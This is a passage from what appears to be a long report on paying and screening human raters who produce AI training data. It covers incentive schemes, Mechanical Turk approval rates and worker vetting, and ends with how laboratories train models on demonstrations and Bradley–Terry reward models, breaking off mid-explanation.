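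Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimated how many checks a company would need on four real sets of comparisons. On three of them, it would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level, even if the checker knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, the company could have to check a few hundred of them every week. A company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the comparisons instead, although it would then need a way to check the experts.

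Their alternative is to show raters some questions twice. In their model, a rater either judges a question carefully or picks one of the two answers at random. If careful raters repeat their own choice 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of questions will match their earlier answers 86% of the time, while someone who always picks at random will match 50% of the time. This method doesn't penalize raters with unusual tastes, because the platform compares each rater's answers only with that rater's earlier ones.

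The weakness is the assumption that careless people choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either would pass every repeated question, and so would a careful rater who is consistently wrong about landlords. Repeated questions can catch random clicking, but a platform needs other evidence of skill.

### What makes careful work worth it

Economists call paying for honest effort a principal–agent problem. The principal (the platform or laboratory) pays for work whose quality depends on the effort of the agent (the rater). The rater knows how much effort went in, but the principal sees only an imperfect sign of it, such as a reviewer's decision. The pay must be high enough for the rater to take the job, and careful work must pay better than careless work.

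Suppose a careful comparison takes 10 minutes and reviewers accept it 90% of the time. A careless one takes 2 minutes and reviewers accept it 50% of the time. The rater values an hour at $20 and earns nothing for rejected work.

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rater's time per task | $3.33 | $0.67 |
| Expected gain at $5 per accepted task | $1.17 | $1.83 |
| Expected gain at $6.67 per accepted task | $2.67 | $2.67 |
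| Expected gain at $8 per accepted task | $3.87 | $3.33 |

With a fixed number of tasks, raters do better by working carefully than by rushing once the price exceeds about $6.67. Careful work costs the rater an extra $2.67 in time and raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, and $2.67 divided by 0.4 is $6.67. A careful rater covers the cost of their time at any price above $3.70, so between $3.70 and $6.67 the platform can find people willing to do the job, but they do better by rushing it.

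Better checking can substitute for higher pay. The necessary price would fall from $6.67 to $3.81 if reviewers accepted only 20% of careless work, and rise to $26.67 if they accepted 80% of it. The price would also rise, to $8.89, if reviewers wrongly rejected more good work, so that careful raters got only 80% of their tasks accepted.

Careless work pays more, however, when raters can take as many tasks as they like. In an hour, the careful rater finishes six tasks, has 5.4 accepted on average and earns $36. The careless rater finishes 30, has 15 accepted and earns $100. Raising the price per accepted task doesn't help, because it increases both amounts in the same proportion. Careful work would pay more per hour only if reviewers accepted fewer than 18% of careless tasks.

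A platform can cap the number of tasks instead. With a limit of 48 a day, a careful rater works eight hours and earns $288 at $6.67 per accepted task. A careless one finishes in 96 minutes, earns $160 and has 6.4 hours left, worth $128 at $20 an hour. Both total $288, so any higher price per task favours care. Mercor pays for recorded time, which also removes the reward for rushing but gives raters a reason to work slowly. That may be why the company tracks their screens.

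The threat of removal does little to deter careless raters if they can return under another name. Suppose the platform reviews each rater after 50 tasks and removes anyone with fewer than 40 accepted. About 99% of careful raters pass the review, and careless ones almost never do. But a careless rater finishes those 50 tasks in 100 minutes and earns about $167 before being removed, and could then do the same under a new name. Identity checks therefore matter for pay as well as for security.

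Platforms must also decide whether to pay an all-or-nothing bonus or to raise pay gradually with measured quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared how much a company loses under each scheme because it can't observe effort directly. When the company already has many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the loss to about a quarter with gradual pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. Raters only have to reach a threshold to earn the bonus, so as the checks become more precise, they can safely reduce their effort until they are just above it. Liu, Cai and colleagues found the same slow improvement for bonuses based on gold questions. These results describe only how quickly the loss shrinks as checks are added, so a simple bonus could still be the better choice with a few dozen checks.

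### Better work as deferred pay

A platform can also reward careful work with access to better-paid work later. In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear analysed a similar arrangement in ordinary careers, in which firms pay people less than they are worth at first and more if they stay. Workers who expect the higher pay risk losing it if they are caught shirking.

The rater in the earlier example earns $5 per accepted task and gains $0.67 on each task by rushing, or about $33 over 50 tasks. If the platform promotes anyone with at least 40 acceptances, a careful rater is almost certain to be promoted and a careless one has almost no chance. A promotion worth more than about $34 would therefore make careful work more profitable than rushing. The platform could provide that by paying promoted raters $5 an hour above their usual rate for ten hours, at a cost of $50 each. Raising the rate for the first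 50 tasks to $6.67 instead would cost $75.

Deferred pay can also sort people by skill, which would help a platform that can't tell at the start who is skilled. Someone who expects to qualify quickly for higher pay may accept low pay at first, while someone who doubts they will ever qualify has less reason to join.

Raters have to believe the promise. A rater who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the better work will exist needs a promotion worth about $67. A vague promise like DataAnnotation's is hard to value, and a rater who lost a good record when Mechanical Turk closed might reasonably prefer the money now.

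When promotion depends on having work accepted, raters also become cautious about which tasks they take. If a difficult medical question has a 30% risk of rejection and an easy one has a 5% risk, a rater close to the promotion threshold should choose the easy one. The people best able to answer hard questions may then avoid them, unless the platform takes difficulty into account.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

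Acceptance depends on a reviewer, who can be wrong or have different tastes. Some economists study whether a platform could do without reviewers and pay raters by comparing their reports with one another.

The obvious scheme pays two raters when they agree, but this rewards guessing what other people will say. Suppose that, across many questions like the tenant's, raters prefer the confident answer 70% of the time. A rater who prefers the cautious answer to one question takes that preference as a sign that the answer is unusually good, and raises their estimate of the chance that a second rater will also prefer it from 30% to 40%. Because that is still below half, the rater is more likely to be paid if they report preferring the confident answer.

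**Peer prediction** corrects for how common each answer is. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out the method in 2005. In their version, the platform uses one rater's report to forecast another's and pays the first rater based on how accurate the forecast is. In a simpler scheme, the platform pays 30 cents when two raters agree on the confident answer and 70 cents when they agree on the cautious one. Someone who prefers the cautious answer can then expect to earn 28 cents on average by saying so and 18 cents by lying. Someone who prefers the confident answer can expect about 22 cents for honesty and 18 cents for lying. Both do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect others to be honest and the platform knows roughly how common each opinion is.

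**The Bayesian truth serum**, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require the platform to know that. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and more again if their own predictions are accurate. Suppose 35% of raters choose B but the group predicted 20%. The score for choosing B is the natural logarithm of 0.35 / 0.20, or about 0.56. If the other 65% choose A and the group predicted 80%, the score for choosing A is about −0.21, so B scores higher even though most raters chose A.

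Raters can expect to score best by answering honestly here because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B usually expects B to be more popular than someone who prefers A does. The person who prefers B therefore thinks the group will probably underestimate B's popularity, and so expects B to be the best-scoring answer. Prelec's argument depends on having many raters who start from the same background beliefs and reason consistently from them. A laboratory that buys one to five judgments per comparison is far from meeting those conditions, and asking for predictions makes every task longer.

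Collusion is a serious weakness of both methods. In the peer-prediction example, honest raters earn about 24 cents per comparison on average. If they all agree in a chat group to report the cautious answer every time, they always match and earn 70 cents each without reading anything. Without known answers, the platform may have trouble telling this from sincere agreement.

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a partial remedy. Their scheme rewards two raters for agreeing on the same question and subtracts a penalty based on how often their answers match on different questions. Raters who give the same answer every time earn nothing, because the reward and the penalty cancel out. But raters who use the same shortcut can still outscore honest ones. If everyone picks the longer answer and the longer one appears first half the time, they match on 100% of shared questions and about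 50% of unrelated ones, for a score of 0.5. Honest raters who agree 70% of the time score only about 0.2. People in a hurry can easily arrive at the same shortcut without conspiring.

A platform could make such agreements risky by mixing in gold questions, but only if raters cannot recognise them. Otherwise, raters can answer the gold questions honestly and collude on the questions the laboratory is paying to have answered.

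### When a platform should allow rejection

When customers can reject work, raters have a reason to try, but customers also have a way to avoid paying. Hu and Zhao model the effect on raters' effort as a contest in *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*. The customer announces what share of submissions it will accept, ranks them by quality and pays only for the best. Workers whose submissions are rejected earn nothing for their effort.

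If the customer accepts everything, workers in the model make no effort, because effort is a burden and they get paid either way. As the acceptance rate falls, the most capable workers can gain more by trying harder. The value of a worker's effort is at most the payment multiplied by the share of work rejected, so the limit is 10% of the payment at a 90% acceptance rate and 40% at a 60% rate. When many people compete, the most capable workers approach this limit, but the less capable tend to submit worse work.

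Hu and Zhao conclude that platforms should charge customers a fee for each rejection, rather than follow the common practice of refunding rejected work in full and setting a minimum acceptance rate. In their model, the fee discourages needless rejections, and workers as a group are better off than with no rejection, because customers offer more for better work.

This conclusion depends on customers being able to rank submissions correctly. That is plausible when the task is drawing a box around a car, but much less so when it is judging a chatbot's answer, where two different opinions can both be defensible. In the model, rejected work is also worthless to the customer, and a rejection does the worker no lasting damage. Mechanical Turk's rules on ownership and approval rates made both assumptions false, so the case for a rejection fee was stronger there than in the model. Hu and Zhao cite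 earlier research in which rejection led workers to avoid unfamiliar customers and stick to safer tasks.

### A quality gate in practice

In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Baidu used several of these ideas to pay people for office work. They built a benchmark of 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and wanted to know how long a junior worker needs for each. They recruited 20 people through interviews and sample tasks. These workers could have had an incentive to work slowly if paid by the hour, or badly if rewarded only for speed.

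At least two people did each task, and a senior expert checked the results. Anyone whose work failed scored 0 for the task and had to revise the work until it passed, with the extra time counted. If only one person needed a revision, the other scored 1.5. If neither did, the team compared their times. When the slower person took more than 1.3 times as long, the faster one scored 2 and the slower one 1. Otherwise both scored 1.5. The team also brought in a third person when the times differed by a large amount.

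The scores determined a daily bonus. Among people whose work met the standard, the top quarter earned 1.5 times their base salary that day and the next quarter earned 1.25 times. If all 20 people met the standard, the bonuses would add 18.75% to the wage bill.

The gate removes much of the advantage of rushing. In the earlier example, the careful rater passes 90% of the time, while the careless one works much faster but passes 50% of the time. If the two are paired, the careless rater scores 2 when both pass, but fails and scores 0 half the time. The careful rater therefore averages about 1.13 points per task and the careless one about 0.98. Rushing could still earn a higher total if the team adds up points over the day and the careless rater finishes more tasks, although time spent on revisions reduces that advantage.

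Ranking people against one another has its own problems. Half receive no bonus even on a day when everyone does excellent work. If they all agreed to slow down, half would still receive bonuses, and the team would record times that were too long.

The scheme also depends on what the expert notices. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that checking every detail at this stage was impractical. They later scored the work with detailed automatic checks, which gave no credit to unusable files and deducted points for accidental damage. The best human submission for each task scored 27.79 out of 100 on average, and zero on 29% of tasks. All of that work had passed the expert's check, so people had earned points towards their bonuses for files that later scored zero.

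## Experiments on pay and on screening by past work

Baidu's team offered its daily bonuses to all 20 workers, so its results can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to different pay and compare their work. They have done this several times on Mechanical Turk, mostly with tasks that take a few minutes and have answers that are easy to check. The evidence on screening is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign work records. Those studies compare people who already have different records and who may differ in many other ways.

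### Raising pay for everyone

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research published two experiments on pay. Workers put traffic-camera photographs in order in one and solved word puzzles in the other. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Paying for each finished puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, Watts presented data like these at the University of Pennsylvania as a reason to doubt that raises improve performance.

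Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that raising pay sometimes improves the quality of work. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Every worker accepted the task for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did, and these workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who heard nothing about a bonus.

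Ho and colleagues think the reason is fear of rejection. They told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment, and every article had one in its first few lines. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who had no guarantee. Ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk therefore seems to reward care a little, because workers suspect that requesters will reject poor work. Earlier experiments used easy tasks or gave detailed instructions, so their workers may have known what work would be accepted and seen no reason to do more when pay rose.

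In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of:

p × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. Both probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a proofreader thinks a second reading would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, and values the time it takes at 15 cents. With no bonus, the second reading is worth 7.5 cents if the task pays 50 cents and 22.5 cents if it pays $1.50, so the proofreader reads again only at the higher rate. If the work is certain to be accepted after one reading, a second is worth nothing at either rate.

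The proofreading results don't fully fit this model. By the reported averages, workers with the guarantee still found about 1.5 more mistakes when they also got the extra dollar, although the model predicts no difference. Some may not have believed the guarantee, and others may have wanted to do good work for a requester who paid well. Pleasant surprise is a less likely explanation, because in a second experiment, which used pairs of images, workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as workers who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar.

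### Bonuses for good work

A bonus that depends on quality can cost less than a raise for everyone. Some of the proofreaders could earn the extra dollar only by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They did about as well as those who got the dollar unconditionally, but cost an average of 97 cents each instead of $1.50.

The bonus has to be large enough for workers to care about it. Ho and colleagues offered other proofreaders 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for reaching the same 75% threshold. The 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Across the amounts, an extra dollar of bonus led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes, but the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

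*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested 14 social and financial incentive schemes on workers who were analysing the content of online material. Most of the schemes made little difference. Four of them tied a bonus to performance, and of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers produced results that differed significantly from ordinary pay. The bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment, which may explain the weak results. With 14 schemes tested, the effect of the penalty could easily be luck. Even if it is real, such a penalty would push raters who compare chatbot answers towards the popular choice.

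The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact threshold for earning it. Proofreaders did better with a threshold of 25% or 75% than with no bonus, although the evidence for 25% was weaker. A threshold of 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. The wording of the threshold had a surprisingly large effect. Each article contained 20 mistakes, so "25% of the mistakes others found" meant at most five, but workers who saw that wording found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who were told to find five. They didn't know the total number of mistakes and may have aimed high to be safe. A platform that keeps its standards vague might get the same benefit on a rater's first task, but the benefit would probably fade as raters learned what passes.

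Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on two more tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing short recordings of people with strong accents.

| Task | Workers | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work | Link between time spent and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 1.3 more mistakes found | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | More correct answers than in any group without it | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute |
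| Copying handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No significant link |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant effect at any of three thresholds | No significant link |

The handwriting task was too easy for a bonus to help much, since workers without one already got 95.2% of the words right. Workers got 75.4% of the words right on the recordings, which left plenty of room for improvement, but trying harder did not help them understand an unfamiliar accent. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the work. The link between time and quality is weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus, because careful people may be both slower and better.

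The tenant's question about nail holes could be either kind of task. A rater who skims answer A and misses its claim about every landlord might catch it on a second reading, which a bonus could encourage. A rater who doesn't know that local law matters could read both answers five times and still choose A. Effort can make up for some of that missing knowledge if the guidelines allow time to look up the law, but it mostly can't if the rater has three minutes.

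### Volunteers and paid workers

Unpaid people sometimes do better work than paid ones. In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) studied Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. Over six weeks in 2023, they paid 115 people recruited through Prolific to add professors to it, while visitors kept editing it for free. They then checked 341 unpaid and 340 paid edits by hand.

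| Information | Unpaid edits correct | Paid edits correct |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 96% | 76% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Year the professor joined | 94% | 50% |
| Research area | 96% | 63% |
| Where the professor earned a doctorate | 98% | 79% |

The year a professor joined is often hard to find, and volunteers were 1.9 times as likely as paid workers to get it right. Naming a research area takes some knowledge of the field, and paid workers made mistakes such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning. Both groups did equally well at identifying the professor's university, which is easy to look up.

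Differences in knowledge and choice of task could account for much of the gap between volunteers and paid workers, so these results don't show that payment makes people careless. The volunteers came to Drafty because they were interested in computer science, and those who answered a survey rated their knowledge of it at 3.8 out of 5. Paid workers rated theirs between 2.4 and 2.9. Prolific workers also had to find a missing professor and fill in every detail, while volunteers could correct a single cell they already knew was wrong.

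Wallace and colleagues also paid workers different rates. Workers were right 79% of the time at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16, but the differences were not statistically significant. Workers chose whether to accept each listing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay either. In the survey, workers paid $8 reported knowing more about computer science than those paid $12 or $16, which could have hidden a benefit from the higher rates.

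In the survey, 121 people, some paid and some unpaid, also made a series of choices between imaginary tasks. Pay mattered most to the paid workers, while the nature of the task, such as whether it was interesting or helped others, mattered most to the volunteers. In both groups, people who had made no mistakes on Drafty cared less about pay than the rest. This is a reason for a laboratory to look for raters who are interested in the subject, but not to pay them less, since the survey did not test how they would work for less money.

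### When approval rates predicted good work

Researchers can't see whether an online participant is asleep or playing with a phone. The Psychonomic Society's article *High quality MTurk data* describes this problem and two remedies that Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti tested on Mechanical Turk in 2014: adding attention checks to a survey and admitting only workers with an approval rate above 95%.

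In the first experiment, workers with approval rates above 95% rarely failed the attention checks and gave better data than workers with lower rates. Attention checks improved the data only among workers with lower rates, and only in some cases. The second experiment confirmed these results, and the best data came from highly rated workers who had also completed many tasks. Researchers could reasonably conclude that a high approval rate made other checks unnecessary, and many adopted 95% as the cutoff.

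### Why approval rates inflate

The 95% rule works only if requesters reject bad work, but most of them hardly ever did. Researchers rejected 0.5% of submissions across 40 million tasks they ran through CloudResearch. About half of them had never rejected anything, and another 38% had rejected less than 1% of submissions. Studies of careless survey answers most often find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor.

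Suppose 10% of all submissions are careless, and the 0.5% that requesters reject are all careless. Requesters are catching one careless submission in 20, so someone who never read a question would still have an approval rate of 95% on average.

Requesters have good reasons to approve poor work. A rejection harms the worker, so a requester who isn't sure whether the work was careless or just odd may prefer to approve it. Many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment. Checking also takes time, and a researcher who has already thrown out a bad response gains nothing more by rejecting it. The rejection would instead help the next requester, who would see a more accurate rating for that worker.

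Strict requesters may also find it harder to recruit. Workers review requesters on outside websites, and *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) tested how much a requester's reputation matters. Requesters with good reputations received work twice as fast as those with bad reputations, and the quality was the same. In a separate experiment, working only for well-reviewed requesters raised a worker's wages by 40%. Workers therefore have good reason to avoid requesters known for rejecting work, and that reputation could delay a requester who needs many responses quickly.

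Other problems weakened the rating. In 2018 researchers noticed a surge in nonsensical answers on Mechanical Turk and blamed automated programs. Later work traced many of these answers to people outside the United States who hid their location to take surveys meant for Americans. Experienced workers had also seen the same attention checks so often that they could pass them without reading the rest of the survey.

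### Vetting workers directly

CloudResearch responded by testing workers itself. It gave them questions that reveal inattention, looked for signs that they were disguising their location, and counted how often researchers had put them on private lists to exclude them from future studies. These lists avoid the main obstacle to rejection, because a researcher can exclude a worker who has already been paid, but workers may never learn why studies have stopped appearing. By the time of the test described below, CloudResearch had approved roughly 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

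The test used 900 people in three groups of 300. One group came from the approved list and one from the blocked list. The third was open to any US worker with the usual record of at least 95% approval and 100 completed tasks. Everyone took the same survey, which lasted about 12 minutes and paid $1.25.

| Result | Approved list | Usual record | Blocked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions right, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
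| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay an implausible price for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers when asked not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

One person offered $780,000 for the soda. The usual record, a 95% approval rate, was no longer enough to screen out careless workers. In the group with that record, 72% passed every attention check, compared with 80% to 90% of similar workers in the 2014 research, and only about 60% correctly described three very simple pictures.

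Vetting helped a lot by these measures, but the survey used the same kinds of question as the vetting, so people who passed the first set of attention checks would be expected to pass the second. The results support using vetted workers for surveys, and they probably apply to rating tasks where the main danger is that people don't read. They provide little evidence about whether an approved worker can tell a good legal answer from a bad one. CloudResearch also benefits when its lists look useful, although the researchers registered their predictions in advance.

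### Amazon's Masters

Workers with Amazon's Masters status did not give more consistent answers than other workers in two studies by Steven Rouse, published in 2020 and summarised in *Master Turkers* (Trenge and Griffith, 2024). The status ought to have been a better signal than the approval rate, because Amazon's own models chose the workers. On a personality questionnaire, the two groups were equally consistent. Rouse had predicted that Masters would be more consistent on a test of cognitive ability, but the other workers' answers tended to be more consistent.

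Trenge and Griffith then ran a similar comparison with 309 workers. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions are more consistent. On a self-esteem questionnaire, alpha was 0.76 for ordinary workers and only 0.34 for Masters. Five of the questionnaire's ten statements were worded in reverse, so anyone who agreed with all ten contradicted themselves. On a second questionnaire, with no reversed statements, the gap was much smaller, at 0.82 compared with 0.73.

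This study's main weakness is that it relied on workers to say whether they were Masters. Half said they were, although CloudResearch reports that most workers on the site were not. People who agree with every statement in a survey may also agree that they are Masters, and this alone could produce the low figure. The survey paid 12 cents and took a little over four minutes on average, or about $1.70 an hour, which gave workers little reason to answer carefully. Rouse's studies and this one give requesters no reason to pay Amazon's extra 5%, but they are not good evidence that real Masters did worse work.

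### What accepted-task thresholds cost newcomers

Many requesters wanted workers with a long record as well as a high approval rate. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that they commonly asked for at least 5,000 accepted tasks. Workers on Reddit said reaching 5,000 had taken them from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months, or nearly 200 hours at 20 hours a week.

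The median wage on Mechanical Turk was $2.54 an hour, and $4.14 on tasks that required a minimum number of accepted tasks. A newcomer earning the overall median would make about $500 by the time they had 5,000 accepted tasks. The same hours at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 would bring in about $1,400. Advice on one worker forum was to forget about money for the first 1,000 tasks and concentrate on the count. A researcher who screened workers by their number of accepted tasks could therefore pay a fair wage and still depend on months of underpaid work they had done for other people.

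To test whether a long record of accepted tasks was worth requiring, Kummerfeld recruited 15 groups of about 15 workers, one for each combination of five ranges of accepted tasks and three ranges of approval rate. Each group did two tasks. In the harder one, workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document. In the easier one, they judged how positive or negative ten short texts were.

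The approval rate mattered on both tasks. On the harder one, fewer than a quarter of workers met the standard in any group with an approval rate below 99%. The number of accepted tasks had a less regular effect. Among workers with approval rates of 99% or above, those with longer records did better on the harder task. On the easier one, the groups with the shortest and longest records did better than those in between. With 15 people in a group, one person changes the result by almost seven percentage points, so such patterns could easily be due to chance.

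Even the clearer pattern on the harder task has another possible cause. 216 people completed the task, but 657 opened it and returned it without finishing, and returns were more common in the groups that scored best. Experienced workers may have been better at recognising a task they would do badly, which is useful to a requester but different from being better at the work. Kummerfeld then tried a looser requirement, accepting anyone with 1,000 tasks and at least 99% approval, and 60 of 92 workers met the standard.

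The importance of a 99% approval rate is consistent with the failure of the 95% rule. When requesters reject only one submission in 200, a worker with 97% approval has been rejected six times as often as usual. That is a warning sign, but a 95% minimum still lets the worker in. A stricter minimum leaves fewer workers to recruit. The study that tested CloudResearch's lists also recruited workers with 99% approval and 1,000 completed tasks, and found fewer than 3,500 of them on the whole site. A high minimum also makes it easier for a single unfair requester to shut a worker out, because three rejections in 200 tasks would put the worker below 99%.

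Kummerfeld instead recommends paying a wide range of people for a short first task and inviting those who do well to the main one. Newcomers then need one good piece of work instead of 5,000 accepted ones. The requester pays for some poor work, and the cost depends on how many people pass. Mercor's paid trials follow the same principle, but each takes hours instead of minutes.

### Tasks that take an hour

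Expert rating is often closer to writing a report than to answering a survey. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of raters at IBM for about a year. The raters held conversations with a chatbot that drew its answers from a collection of documents. After each question, they checked which documents the chatbot had used, searched for better ones and corrected its answer.

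Seven raters worked for IBM and earned an hourly wage. Another 40 worked through an outside company, which paid them for each accepted conversation and nothing extra for redoing rejected work. The hourly raters took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, and the others took 30 to 45. The hourly raters' conversations were longer, averaging 7.6 questions compared with 4.2, and contained more than twice as many corrected answers. 87% of the hourly raters' conversations passed IBM's final review, compared with 69% of the others'.

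The theory of rushing would predict this, but IBM did not assign people to the two kinds of pay. The hourly raters could message the researchers and get an immediate answer, while the outside raters had to go through an intermediary. Most of the hourly raters had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside raters who answered a survey had less than three. The hourly raters also did the final review, so they were comparing their own group's work with that of strangers. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, even if pay had no effect.

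Rushing may not have saved time. The outside company rejected 309 of its raters' 800 conversations before IBM's review. If 69% of the remaining 61% then passed that review, only about 42% passed both checks. At around 38 minutes per attempt, each conversation that passed both took about 90 minutes of an outside rater's time, compared with about 78 minutes for an hourly rater. Much of the outside raters' time was unpaid, since they earned nothing for rejected work.

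The outside company rejected 39% of submissions, while researchers using CloudResearch rejected 0.5%. So approval rates don't have to inflate when someone is paid to check the work, and a good record under such a system should mean more than one on Mechanical Turk did. But checking is expensive. IBM's raters took 30 to 45 minutes to review a conversation, as long as an outside rater took to write one. A platform that tries to save money on reviewers could end up with the same inflated approval rates.

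Raters with a long record of past work can also get complex tasks wrong. In IBM's survey, three of the ten outside raters who had written more than 100 conversations described the steps in the wrong order, as did some raters who considered themselves proficient in the technology. All seven hourly raters got the order right, though none claimed to be an expert. Asking someone to show how they would do the task may therefore be a better test than asking about their experience.

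Less evidence exists on comparisons of chatbot answers. The 2025 test of gold questions on Prolific used real comparisons but did not vary the pay. Ho and colleagues suggest cheaply testing any task first by paying a small group a fixed amount and seeing whether those who spend longer do better. A laboratory could try this with 50 lawyers and a set of legal questions whose answers other lawyers have already settled. If the slower lawyers were no more accurate, a bonus would probably be wasted, and the laboratory would do better to spend the money finding lawyers who know the relevant law.

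## How laboratories say they train on rated and written answers

Several AI companies have published papers on how they chose raters, how much work they bought and how they trained models on it. The papers describe the companies' own products, and the most detailed ones are several years old, but they cover the whole process from a rater's judgment to a trained model. The training methods can be written as a few short formulas, which also determine what a chatbot learns when raters disagree.

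### Training on demonstrations

A chatbot writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the tokens the rater wrote by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …]

Suppose a rater's answer to the tenant begins "Often not". If the model gives "Often" a 2% chance of coming first and "not" a 50% chance of coming next, the two words add 3.91 and 0.69 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Raising the chance of "Often" to 20% would cut its contribution to 1.61. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of models that Meta released for download. In training them, Meta counted only the loss on the answer's tokens and ignored the prompt's, so the models learned to write answers rather than questions.

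The formula treats all tokens alike. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. Meta had reviewers check each demonstration and either approve it, fix small problems themselves or reject it with written feedback.

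Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets because a smaller number from its own vendors gave better results. It stopped collecting vendor demonstrations at 27,540. By then it had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. A model that already writes as well as the raters learns little from their demonstrations. Raters may still be able to tell which of two good answers is better, so Meta moved its spending towards having them compare answers.

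### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most laboratories that have described their reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often people will prefer one answer to another from the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A, the confident reply about nail holes. The odds in favour of A are then 3 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1.10 is equivalent to a lead of about 191 rating points.

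The laboratory finds the scores by training the reward model to reduce this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(z) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). When three raters in four prefer A, the average loss depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap in A's favour | Predicted share preferring A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.562 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.799 |

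The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the split in the raters' votes. A model that gives the majority's choice far too high a probability has a higher loss than one that predicts an even split, because the remaining 25% of votes then add heavily to the loss. Each rater only picks A or B, and the 75% figure comes from many picks, on this pair or on similar ones.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction. In its InstructGPT project, an early effort to make GPT-3 follow instructions, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the example answers its raters had written averaged 0.

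The basic formula assumes that people almost never choose the worse answer when the gap is large, but raters sometimes press the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability that a rater picks A to 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B). A 75% preference then implies a slightly larger gap, about 1.25. The adjustment also reduces the effect of a careless vote. If A is ahead by 7 points and someone picks B, the loss is about 3 instead of about 7.

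In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether the percentages predicted by Anthropic's reward models were accurate. They were very accurate when the model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and slightly too cautious when it was also trained on comparisons of harmful answers. The researchers were testing predictions of which answer raters prefer, not which answer is correct.

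**Rankings** produce many comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,207 training prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

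**Strength of preference** adds information that a simple choice loses. Meta's raters marked the answer they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta then subtracted a margin, m, from the gap:

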